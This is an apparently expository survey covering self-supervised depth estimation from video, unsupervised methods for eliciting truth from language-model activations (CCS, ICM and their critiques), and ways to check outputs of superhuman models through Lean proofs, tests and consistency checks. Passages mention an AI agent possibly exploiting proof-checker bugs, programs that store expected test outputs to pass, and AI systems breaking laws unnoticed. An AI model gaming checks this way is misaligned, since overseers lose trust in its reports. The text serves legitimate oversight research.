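Training on video from one camera assumes that only the camera moves. Suppose the pixel in the first example belongs to a car 10 meters ahead, driving at the camera's speed. The gap never changes, so the car stays at column 740 and row 270. The formula gives that position only if the predicted depth is very large.

| Predicted depth | Distance between the predicted and actual positions |
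|---|---|
| 10 meters (correct) | 39 pixels |
| 20 meters | 17 pixels |
| 50 meters | 6.5 pixels |
| 100 meters | 3.2 pixels |
| Infinite | 0 |

If the camera advances by c while the gap to an object shrinks by r, the images match best when the predicted depth is c/r times the true depth. For a parked car, r equals c, so the prediction is correct. For a car moving in the same direction at 90% of the camera's speed, the predicted depth is ten times the true depth. For an oncoming car at the camera's speed, it is half the true depth.

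The depth network takes one frame at a time as input, so it cannot directly distinguish a moving car from a parked one. Cars in the lane ahead often keep pace with the camera, so the network learns to predict that they are extremely far away. Its depth maps then have holes where those cars should be. More video of the same kind would not help, because it would contain the same error.

Predicting a separate motion for each car doesn't solve the problem either. *Depth Prediction Without the Sensors* (2018) points out that a huge, distant car making a large movement can look the same as a small, nearby car making a small one. It therefore constrains the size of objects. If cars are about 1.5 meters tall, a car that is 105 pixels tall in our example must be about 10 meters away.

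Zhou and colleagues trained a network to learn which pixels to ignore. The trivial solution is to ignore every pixel, so they added an auxiliary term that rewards keeping pixels. The learned mask lowered their error only from 22.1% to 20.8%.

The system Monodepth2, which Godard, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018) describe in *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, uses a simpler rule. It keeps a pixel only if

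error after warping < error without warping

where the right side compares the pixel with the same position in the neighboring frame. A car at the camera's speed already matches without warping, so the rule drops it from the loss. When the camera stops at a red light, the rule can drop the whole frame.

In our example, the rule should also work for a car driving at 90% of the camera's speed. That car shifts by about 3 pixels, but the correct depth predicts a shift of 39. Leaving the frame unwarped usually gives a better match, so the rule drops the pixel from the loss, which then doesn't push the prediction away from the correct depth. An oncoming car shifts by 104 pixels. Warping with the correct depth comes closer to that shift than not warping, so the pixel stays in the loss and training still pushes the car's predicted depth toward half its true distance.

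The rule only removes a misleading signal, so the network must learn the depth of cars ahead from other examples, such as parked cars. Monodepth2's error rose from 11.5% to 12.0% without the rule, and to 12.3% when a learned mask like that of Zhou and colleagues replaced it.

### Hidden and shiny surfaces

A pole or another car may hide a surface in the next frame, so even the correct depth matches that surface's pixel to the wrong color. Monodepth2 compares each pixel with both the previous and the next frame and counts only the smaller error. If the errors are 0.02 and 0.40, the loss is 0.02, whereas the usual average of 0.21 would push the network away from the correct depth. Adding only this change to a basic version of the system reduced its error from 14.0% to 12.2%. The change can't help if the surface is hidden in both neighboring frames.

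Reflections break the assumption that a surface has the same color from every angle. When a flat shop window reflects a building across the street, the reflection moves as though the building stood behind the glass, so the best-matching depth is too large. Godard and colleagues report failures on reflective, distorted and color-saturated areas.

### Results on KITTI

Researchers usually tested these methods on KITTI, a dataset recorded from a car with cameras and a laser scanner. The table gives each method's average error, as a percentage of the true depth, on the same 697 test images. It includes two networks trained on measured depths, an early one by Eigen and colleagues and a later one called DORN.

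| Method | Training signal | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Eigen and colleagues | Measured depth | 20.3 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Video from one camera | 20.8 |
| Godard and colleagues, 2016 | Pairs of images | 14.8 |
| Monodepth2 | Video from one camera | 11.5 |
| Monodepth2 | Pairs of images | 10.9 |
| Monodepth2 | Both | 10.6 |
| DORN | Measured depth | 7.2 |

The label-free methods soon outperformed the early supervised network but not the best later one. Monodepth2 started from a network pretrained on labeled photographs of objects. Without that pretraining, its error on video from one camera was 13.2%.

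Scores for video from one camera also depend on measured depths at test time. Because the scale is unknown, researchers multiply each predicted depth map by whatever number makes its median correct. Godard and colleagues instead used one number for all the test images, with more accurate reference depths. Monodepth2's error rose from 9.0% to 10.9%, but that of Zhou and colleagues' network rose from 17.6% to 25.8%, so its scale had varied considerably between images.

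### Large models and the return of labels

The leading general-purpose depth models now learn mainly from labels. The survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) describes a shift to models that start from large pretrained image networks and train on large collections of images labeled with depth. Researchers still use photometric training for small models, as in *Signal Scaffolding* (2026).

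Published scores for the two approaches are hard to compare. *Towards Robust Driving Perception* (2026) explains that researchers usually correct only the median of a label-free model's depths and test them against sparse laser points, but give the large models a least-squares fit and denser reference depths. Monodepth2's error fell from 11.5% to 9.0% mostly because the reference depths changed, without any retraining.

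In *VGGT-Ω*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with up to 10 billion parameters to predict depth and camera positions from a set of images. They used about 4 million labeled scenes and sequences, and they recommend that roughly 80% of the training samples be synthetic, since a simulator supplies exact depths. They spent considerable time on label-free methods that rebuild one view from others, but none of these helped. The only label-free method that helped was a teacher-student method, in which one copy of the model learns to match another copy's predictions on altered versions of the same video. Replacing 10% of the training steps with this method reduced the error in 3D positions slightly, from 0.073 to 0.070. The method also needed a model already trained on labels, and they write that label-free reconstruction "remains an open problem".

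One program uses reprojection to make depth labels for ordinary videos. It estimates camera positions and depths with older geometric methods, projects each depth map into the other views, and keeps only the pixels whose depths agree. This and other filters kept 0.8 million of about 40 million videos. To avoid the problem of the car ahead, the program also discards depths in regions that are likely to be moving, which leaves them without labels.

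Training from scratch on unlabeled images can work for static scenes. *E-RayZer* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares its model with an earlier one, RayZer, that also learned by rebuilding hidden views. In one test, E-RayZer estimated the relative camera position to within 5 degrees for 84.5% of image pairs, compared with 0.0% for RayZer, even though RayZer's images were closer to the real ones (25.9 against 24.3 on a standard scale).

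RayZer satisfied the constraint without learning the geometry. It drew the images with a neural network, so its camera positions only had to be usable by that network, and it could partly rely on interpolating between frames. E-RayZer represents the scene as colored blobs at definite positions in space and draws them with a fixed formula, which rules out many of these shortcuts.

The order of training also mattered. E-RayZer reached 4.0% on another dataset when it trained on all kinds of image sets from the start, but 72.0% when it began with views that overlapped heavily. The program that measured overlap had learned from 3D labels, but a label-free substitute did equally well, at 73.2%.

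Zhao and colleagues compared E-RayZer with a supervised model that had a matching architecture and was trained on the same images. When both were trained on one dataset, the supervised model was better on new scenes from that dataset (79.6% against 72.0%), but E-RayZer was better on all eight other datasets at the 5-degree threshold. When both were trained on a mixture of seven datasets, the supervised model was better on all four test sets. Training first without labels and then with them gave 87.3%, against 79.6% for training with labels alone.

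*MaskedVGGT* (Zou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) also trains on unlabeled images before using labels, but it doesn't reconstruct the images. It hides most of some views and trains the model to predict the hidden parts of an internal description that a second copy of the model computes from the complete views. The model could do this trivially if every description were the same, so the method forces the descriptions to spread over many categories. The table compares small models trained for the same total number of steps, with labels used either throughout or only at the end.

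| Preparation | Camera score (higher is better) | Depth error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 | 22.0% |
| Pretrained image network, then labels throughout | 35.9 | 13.5% |
| E-RayZer | 46.9 | 19.7% |
| MaskedVGGT, with the same pretrained image network | 54.2 | 12.3% |

E-RayZer's pretraining improved estimates of camera position much more than estimates of depth. The pretrained image network accounts for much of MaskedVGGT's lower depth error, since training on labels alone with the same network reached an error of 13.5%.

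Geometric constraints can also help adapt a trained model to new video. *GPA-VGGT* (2026) does this for long unlabeled recordings, and *PURE* (2026) does it for scenes with moving objects by requiring camera positions to agree with matched points. *Re-Depth Anything* (Bhattarai and Rhodin, 2025) refines depth estimates for a single photograph, which has no second frame to match. It relights the predicted surface and uses an image-generating model to guide the correction.

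*TrajVG* (2026) tracks points through unlabeled videos and requires the predicted 3D scene to agree with the tracks. With the tracks alone, the scale could drift and the model could match the tracks with the wrong geometry, so the method also uses labeled data to fix the scale.

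## Separating true from false statements in a language model without labels

Language models learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote, some of which is false. Further training on human ratings can also reward false answers, because raters may approve answers whose errors they can't detect. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for knowledge in a model's *activations*, the numbers its internal layers compute as it processes text, instead of in its answers. They assumed that if the activations record which statements are true, that record should obey the rules of logic, and they used two of those rules in place of labels.

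### A statement and its negation

The method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), starts with unanswered yes-or-no questions. It turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The language model processes both, and a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input, gives each statement a probability of being true. The probe is a logistic regression, and training changes only its weights.

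The most obvious difference between the two statements is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, the method subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from the activations of each "Yes" statement, and does the same for the "No" statements.

If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities for the two statements, the loss for one question is

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

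The first term requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to sum to 1. The second requires at least one of them to be close to zero.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each term alone has a trivial solution, like the constant outputs in the tracking experiments. A probe can minimize the first term by assigning every statement a probability of 0.5, and the second by assigning 0. With both terms, the best constant is 0.4, which has a loss of 0.20, so a probe with a lower loss must be responding to its input.

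The method answers "yes" when ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻) is above 0.5, meaning p⁺ is larger than p⁻. Swapping the two probabilities for every question leaves the loss unchanged but reverses every answer, as the table shows. Minimizing the loss therefore doesn't establish which of the probe's two groups contains the true statements. Burns and colleagues scored both ways of assigning true and false to the groups against the labels and reported the higher accuracy.

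The paper also suggests a way to tell, without labels, which group contains the true statements. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "Paris is in Spain" in different groups. One of them is false, so "cats are mammals and Paris is in Spain" is also false, and the group the probe puts it in is the false one. This works because if true and false were swapped, "and" would behave like "or".

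### Accuracy in 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, story endings and questions about a passage. In each dataset, the two possible answers were correct equally often. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for five of the models. Burns and colleagues left out the sixth, T0, because its training data included nine of the ten datasets.

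| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ask the model | 62.8 |
| Ask the model, then adjust its answers to a 50/50 split | 67.2 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 71.2 |
| Logistic regression trained on labels | 83.7 |

The adjustment in the second row is a class-proportion constraint and accounts for about half of the difference between asking the model and using the probe. The probe beat the adjusted answers by 12.7 points on T5 but did 2.2 points worse on RoBERTa.

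In another test, Burns and colleagues put several absurd answers before each question, such as the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This lowered the adjusted accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correct answers before the question had a similar effect, so the extra text may simply have confused the model, rather than led it to answer falsely while its activations still recorded the truth.

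Burns and colleagues found stronger evidence that the probe doesn't just copy the model's answers by testing it where those answers were much less informative. They put the word "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the text and used a version of the model DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. The probe classified 93.7% of Amazon reviews correctly, compared with 71.6% for the model's own outputs.

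### Every yes-or-no feature has zero loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not favor truth over any other feature. Let h(q) be any function that gives each question q a 0 or a 1, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. Consider a probe with

p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q)

The two probabilities sum to 1, so the first term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the second term is zero too. The answer is

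½(h(q) + 1 − (1 − h(q))) = h(q)

The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its answers are exactly h.

For ten questions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such functions. The constraints reduce the possible labelings of the 20 statements from about a million to 1,024, but every set of answers to the ten questions is still possible. This matches the first row in the email example, where the designer had fixed nothing.

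A second theorem covers probes that give probabilities other than 0 and 1. Replacing p with 1 − p on any set of questions changes the probe's answers to those questions but not its loss. The theorem requires a small correction to the second term of the loss, because the original term slightly favors low probabilities.

The theorems don't show that training will find a wrong feature, or even that a probe can express one. A logistic regression can detect only features that the activations encode along a single direction, so it probably can't count letters. As with the threshold in the email example, the model class rules out most wrong answers. But a language model's activations encode many features this way, and which one the probe finds depends on its inductive bias.

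### An inserted word and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues added other features to the text to see what the probe would find. They first took a set of film reviews and added "Banana" to the end of a random half and "Shed" to the rest. With Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%, or chance. Many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting points, instead identified the inserted word with 100% accuracy.

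Both statements in a pair end with the same word, so a probe that detected only "Banana" would give them equal probabilities and have a high loss. A probe with a low loss has to respond to a combination of the word and the answer, such as "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed". This combination is the exclusive-or of the two, which the activations evidently encoded.

In a more realistic test, the text described a character named Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave her randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the statement, without representing an opinion at all.

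A third test used a few examples to show that Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. It never stated her opinion about the text being classified. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong topic, as Alice would, though they did well on other topics. This is weaker evidence of failure than it appears, because the statements began with "Alice says", so a probe that predicted Alice's answer was arguably judging them correctly.

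The effects were also weaker in a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, where the probes consistently found Alice's opinion only when the text repeated it several times. In all the experiments, a logistic regression trained on labels still worked well, so the activations contained the correct answers even when the methods without labels missed them.

### Whether truth is unusually prominent

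Burns and colleagues could accept the proof and still defend the method, because they also argue that truth is easy to find. The two statements in a pair are almost identical except that one is true and the other false, so truth should account for much of the difference between their activations. A probe trained on a single pair sometimes did well. *Principal component analysis*, which finds the direction along which the differences vary most and uses no rule of logic, averaged 70.1% accuracy, only 1.1 points below contrast-consistent search.

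Farquhar and colleagues interpret this similarity differently. They found that the two methods gave the same answer more often than their accuracies would predict if they were independent, which suggests that the logical constraints contribute little. Both methods find whatever feature is most prominent, and in the 2022 datasets that feature was often correctness. Adding Alice's opinion makes the statements also differ in whether they agree with her, and this difference can be the larger one.

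Another reply is that only a few features in a model will behave like truth, so people could list them all and choose among them. Even with 1,000 candidates, ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions with known answers would be enough to pick one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model can predict internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs can be consistent.

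More rules of logic would exclude features like "Banana", but they would not necessarily exclude the beliefs of a consistent person. For example, the test with "and" would not exclude the beliefs of someone who wrongly thinks that Paris is in Spain, because that person will also accept "cats are mammals and Paris is in Spain".

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to remove the competing features instead. The method sorts the pairs into clusters by their activations and subtracts a separate average within each cluster, so that differences between clusters disappear. In a later test with a professor's opinion in the text, cluster normalization was not appreciably better than the original method.

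### Searching for labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, rely much less on logic. Their method, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), labels a whole dataset with a pretrained language model and then trains the model on these labels. It searches for the set of labels D with the highest score

U(D) = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples) − (number of contradictions)

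The sum measures *mutual predictability*. To compute each term, the program shows the model all the other examples with their labels and records the probability it assigns to the remaining label. The sum is high when the labels follow a pattern that the model recognizes. The second part counts violations of simple rules, such as the rule that two different answers to a math problem can't both be correct. The weight α starts at 50.

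One of the paper's examples has four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

There are 16 ways to label the four statements true or false. Exactly one statement in each opposing pair should be true, which leaves four labelings. Mutual predictability is higher for the two labelings that give statements 2 and 4 the same label, since both statements favor the honest option. Each of these two labelings reverses the other, and what the model has learned about the word "harmless" determines that 2 and 4 are the true statements. The wording of the task therefore determines which label means true, which the CCS loss did not.

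A dataset of 2,000 examples has far too many labelings to check, so the program searches step by step:

1. Give eight examples random labels.
2. Pick another example, preferring unlabeled ones that a rule connects to examples already labeled.
3. Give it the label that the model considers most probable, given the others.
4. If this contradicts an existing label, try the permitted combinations for the two examples and keep the best.
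5. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U by d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T).

The number T starts at 10 and falls as the search continues. The search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers U by 5 at the first step, but only an 8% chance by step 57. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape poor labelings. When Wen and colleagues made all eight initial labels wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately.

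The table compares models trained or prompted with labels from different sources. The labels in the third column come from the benchmark, except for Alpaca, where one person labeled each example. Figures are percentages of test examples classified correctly.

| Task | ICM | Benchmark or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this math solution correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
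| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 | – |

On the last task, five human annotators got only 60% right, so the method recovered an ability they lacked. On Alpaca, a majority vote of four people determined the correct answers, so the result shows better agreement with people, not better judgment than theirs.

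Wen and colleagues also used a variant of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as an assistant trained on Anthropic's production human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on math and coding. The judge was another model that Anthropic uses in production.

The rules mattered most on Alpaca. Without them, the search almost always gave every example the same label, a trivial solution that makes each label easy to predict from the others. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA.

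The method fails if nothing leads the model to the intended concept. Wen and colleagues made pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which was better. Accuracy was no higher than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through theory, finding that methods of this kind succeed when the pretrained model already approximates the process that generated the data. Pretraining then supplies the information that labels would otherwise provide.

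### Simpler methods and a failed replication

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, came close to these results without searching for mutual predictability. In one method, they asked the model to judge each answer, changed judgments to remove contradictions, and trained the model on the whole corrected set. This almost matched training on correct labels for GSM8K and Alpaca. With the full training sets, which were over ten times larger, training on correct labels gained about 10 points, while the simple methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed.

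They had trouble reproducing ICM itself, even with settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% during the search and then fell to about 46% before the program had labeled all 256 examples. Knowing when to stop would require labels to detect the peak, as it did for Merialdo's taggers.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the TruthfulQA result may depend on the correct labels, because the consistency rule used information about which answers to a question share a correct label. If six answers share a label and one is obviously false, the program can mark the other five false without evaluating them.

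### When another feature is more prominent

All these datasets made the task easier because no other feature competed strongly with the correct answer. When one does, mutual predictability doesn't prevent the search from choosing labels that follow that feature instead. Suppose each of 100 math problems comes with a professor's answer, which is right half the time. The model can predict each correct label from the others with probability 0.8, because the math is hard, but it can predict whether the professor agrees with probability 0.95. The correct labels score 100 × ln 0.8 = −22, while labels that match the professor's view score 100 × ln 0.95 = −5. Neither set contains a contradiction, so the search should prefer the labels that match the professor's view.

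Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this kind of competition with Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model. They used a substitute for ICM that needs less compute and repeatedly puts the model's own labels into its prompt as examples. They also tested contrast-consistent search, principal component analysis and a probe trained on an easy labeled dataset.

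Each math problem had one correct and one incorrect solution. When the text said that a professor had reached the same answer as a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to a random solution lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense lowered it by less than 2. The professor's opinion was presumably more prominent in the model than the punctuation or tense.

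The competing feature can also be part of the subject matter. In one dataset, each political statement had a label for accuracy and another for whether it was left-wing, and the two were uncorrelated. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, almost every method's answers matched the political label better than the accuracy label. The exception was a method that combined many principal components. But even this method made a similar error on another dataset, where the prompt asked whether comments were sexually explicit and the answers tracked whether they were toxic.

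Unbalanced classes also caused problems. Canavan and colleagues trained the methods to separate safe sequences of computer commands from those that download and run malware. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, the methods trained on these sequences ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one at most 75% of the time. The probe trained on other, easier labels reached 87% with a larger model but only 67% with the small one.

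The results with math solutions were less predictable. When every solution in the training set was incorrect, the probes did as well as with balanced data, or better. Subtracting the averages should have removed the difference between true and false in this case, because every "Yes" statement was false and every "No" statement was true. When every solution was correct, the probes did much worse.

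### Evidence on questions people cannot answer

On ordinary benchmarks, truth and human belief are nearly the same feature. If people answer 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, a probe that reports what people believe scores 95%, far above the 71.2% in the 2022 experiments. Only the other 50 questions distinguish the two features, and the probe gets all of them wrong. Labels for easy questions don't help distinguish them either, because both features give the same answers to those questions.

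A better test uses questions where people are usually wrong but researchers have the answers from another source. The blog posts are one example, since the bloggers had stated their gender. The result shows that a method can be more accurate than human annotators, but not what would happen if most people held the same wrong belief and the model represented it prominently. Shrivastava and colleagues also got about 75% accuracy on this task just by asking the model, so there was less hidden knowledge to recover than the annotators' 60% suggests.

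Confidence might also separate the features. On a question too hard for any person, a feature that represents human belief should be close to 50/50, while the model's own knowledge might strongly favor one answer. But a method can be confident without knowing anything. Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, and every method that worked without labels spread its scores about as widely on the opinions as on the math. Their summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), also reports that the method that reused its own labels classified all the liberal opinions as correct.

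A model's actions may reveal knowledge that its statements do not. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test that asks a model for a probability, gives it a decision to make, and then checks whether the decision helps predict the true outcome once the stated probability is known. If a model assigns every patient a 50% chance of being ill but recommends treatment mainly for those who turn out to be ill, its decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. This result would support the claim that the model has hidden knowledge, but it wouldn't show that a particular probe had found it.

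The test still needs the true outcomes. It can use questions about future events, because nobody knows the answers when the model responds but anyone can check them later. To pass, a method would have to stay accurate on the questions where most people had expected the wrong outcome.

For some of the most important uses, researchers have no known answers to check a method against, even later. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Researchers can add competing features to similar questions with known answers and reject methods that detect those features instead of truth, but they can only test the features they think of. If a method fails on the real cases, they may not discover the failure until it has done serious harm.

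## Checking the outputs of models that outperform their supervisors

Researchers who cannot confirm that a probe has found the truth inside a model can check the model's outputs instead. People can sometimes check answers they could not have found themselves, but passing some checks is stronger evidence of correctness than passing others.

| Check | What a pass proves | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
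| Formal proof checker | The formal statement is true | The statement may differ from what people meant |
| Software tests | The program works on the tested inputs | Its behavior on all other inputs |
| Consistency between answers | The answers do not contradict each other | All of the answers |

### A proof of 17 million lines

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Anthropic's AI model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take 197 days.

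*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a computer checks every step of a formal proof down to the basic rules of logic. If the proof passes, the formal statement is true, so nobody has to read the whole proof to know that it is right. Many different proofs could pass, but this is harmless because any of them would establish the theorem.

People still had to verify four things, which the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) set out in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*:

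1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people confirmed this within a day.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

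Sutherland (2026) also confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. This check rules out a file that declares the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and "proves" it in one line.

Proof checkers can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in such bugs in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had seen no agent try this unless someone asked it to. Breitner's checker, which accepted the Riemann proof, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false one.

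No program can confirm that the statement matches what people meant. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Natural numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false.

Formalizing a theorem incorrectly as a false statement is fairly safe, since a false statement has no valid proof. A true statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because Lean can accept a proof of it while the intended theorem remains unproved. For example, if the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem covered only n = 4, Lean would accept an argument that Fermat found in the seventeenth century.

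Checking the statement can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of those definitions. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

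### Software tests

Most programs have no formal statement of what they should do, so programmers run them on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. A correct program must pass these tests, but passing them doesn't prove it correct. For example, if a list-sorting program is tested on three lists, a program that stores the three expected outputs will pass without sorting anything.

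Random tests that the author of the program has not seen prevent this. A program that fails on a fraction e of inputs passes m random tests with probability

(1 − e)ᵐ

A program that fails on 1% of inputs has only a 5% chance of passing 300 tests. One that fails on 1 input in 10,000 has a 97% chance, so tests are poor at finding rare failures, even serious ones.

For some tasks, a program can check each output without knowing the expected one. For example, a sorted list must be in order and contain the same items as the original. These two rules are sufficient, but if the designer forgets the second, a sorting program that always returns an empty list passes.

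### Contradictions in chess, forecasts and bail decisions

Many answers can't be checked with a formal proof or a test. For these cases, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes rules of the form "if the inputs are related in this way, the correct answers must be related in that way". A model that breaks such a rule has made at least one mistake, even if nobody knows the right answers.

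Fluri and colleagues began with chess, where programs already play far better than people. Anyone can see who won a game, but people can't reliably judge whether a program's rating of one position is right. The program Leela Chess Zero rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). They changed positions in ways that should leave the rating the same, after allowing for whose turn it is, and measured how often it shifted.

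| Change | Positions tested | Rating shifts by over 0.05 | Rating shifts by over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the program's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after the move it recommended, which allowed White to force checkmate. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A search program that repeatedly modified positions to make the contradictions larger found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

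Forecasting models from 2023 made contradictory forecasts much more often. The next table gives the percentage of cases with a violation score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1 | 52.6 | 10.9 |
| Rewording a question does not change the answer | 30.8 | 12.5 |
| Sports records and running totals move in one direction over time | 42.0 | 16.0 |
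| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6 | 58.8 |

Fluri and colleagues then told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together. Negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but rewording failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, so following one rule did not make the model more consistent in general.

They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to make bail decisions for 1,560 suspects, then changed the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Another model predicted whether a legal case involved a human rights violation. When it had predicted no violation, rewording the fact it weighted most heavily reversed the prediction half the time.

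### When 0.7 and 0.5 cannot both be right

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.5. The two should sum to 1, so at least one is off by 0.1 or more, but we can't tell which from the contradiction alone. The correct pair could be 0.7 and 0.3, or 0.5 and 0.5, or even 0.2 and 0.8.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure a contradiction by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. For probabilities p and q of an event and its negation, the profit is

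−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Here it is 0.043, well above their threshold of 0.01, which is the value for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 on the two outcomes. The best bets are based on a probability of about 0.6 for the event and 0.4 for its negation. These probabilities come from the same square-root compromise that made two classifiers agree in posterior regularization. If 0.7 was correct, the compromise makes the forecast for the event wrong.

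A forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything has no contradiction to find here. It satisfies seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten rules, including the ones about negation and rewording. One of the three it breaks is

P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)

because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. On questions written from news articles, the three rules that exclude this trivial solution were also the best guides to accuracy. Across forecasters, their betting scores had correlations of 0.63 to 0.75 with forecasting error, while the negation rule had a correlation of −0.36.

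A forecaster can satisfy all ten rules and still be useless. For example, one that treats unrelated events as separate coin flips gives "A and B" a probability of 0.25 and "A or B" a probability of 0.75. These probabilities obey the laws of probability but contain no information about A or B.

### Making forecasts consistent

Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that replaces contradictory answers with a compromise between them. This made its forecasts more consistent on the rules the team used, but did not reliably make them more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

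Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to an event and 0.5 to its negation. Changing these to 0.6 and 0.4 makes them sum to 1 and lowers their average squared error, but only by 0.01, whether or not the event happens. If the event happens, the squared error of the first probability rises from 0.09 to 0.16, so the change makes the result worse when only that probability matters.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues made forecasts both more consistent and more accurate in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026). For each question, they generated related ones, such as whether a candidate will win by at least 1% and by at least 5%. A forecaster based on GPT-5.1 answered each question separately, and then a smaller model read all the answers and their reasoning and revised the probabilities. The table shows changes from the original forecasts, and negative numbers are improvements.

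| Method | Squared error | Failures to sum to 1 | Failures on nested events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86.1% | −82.5% |
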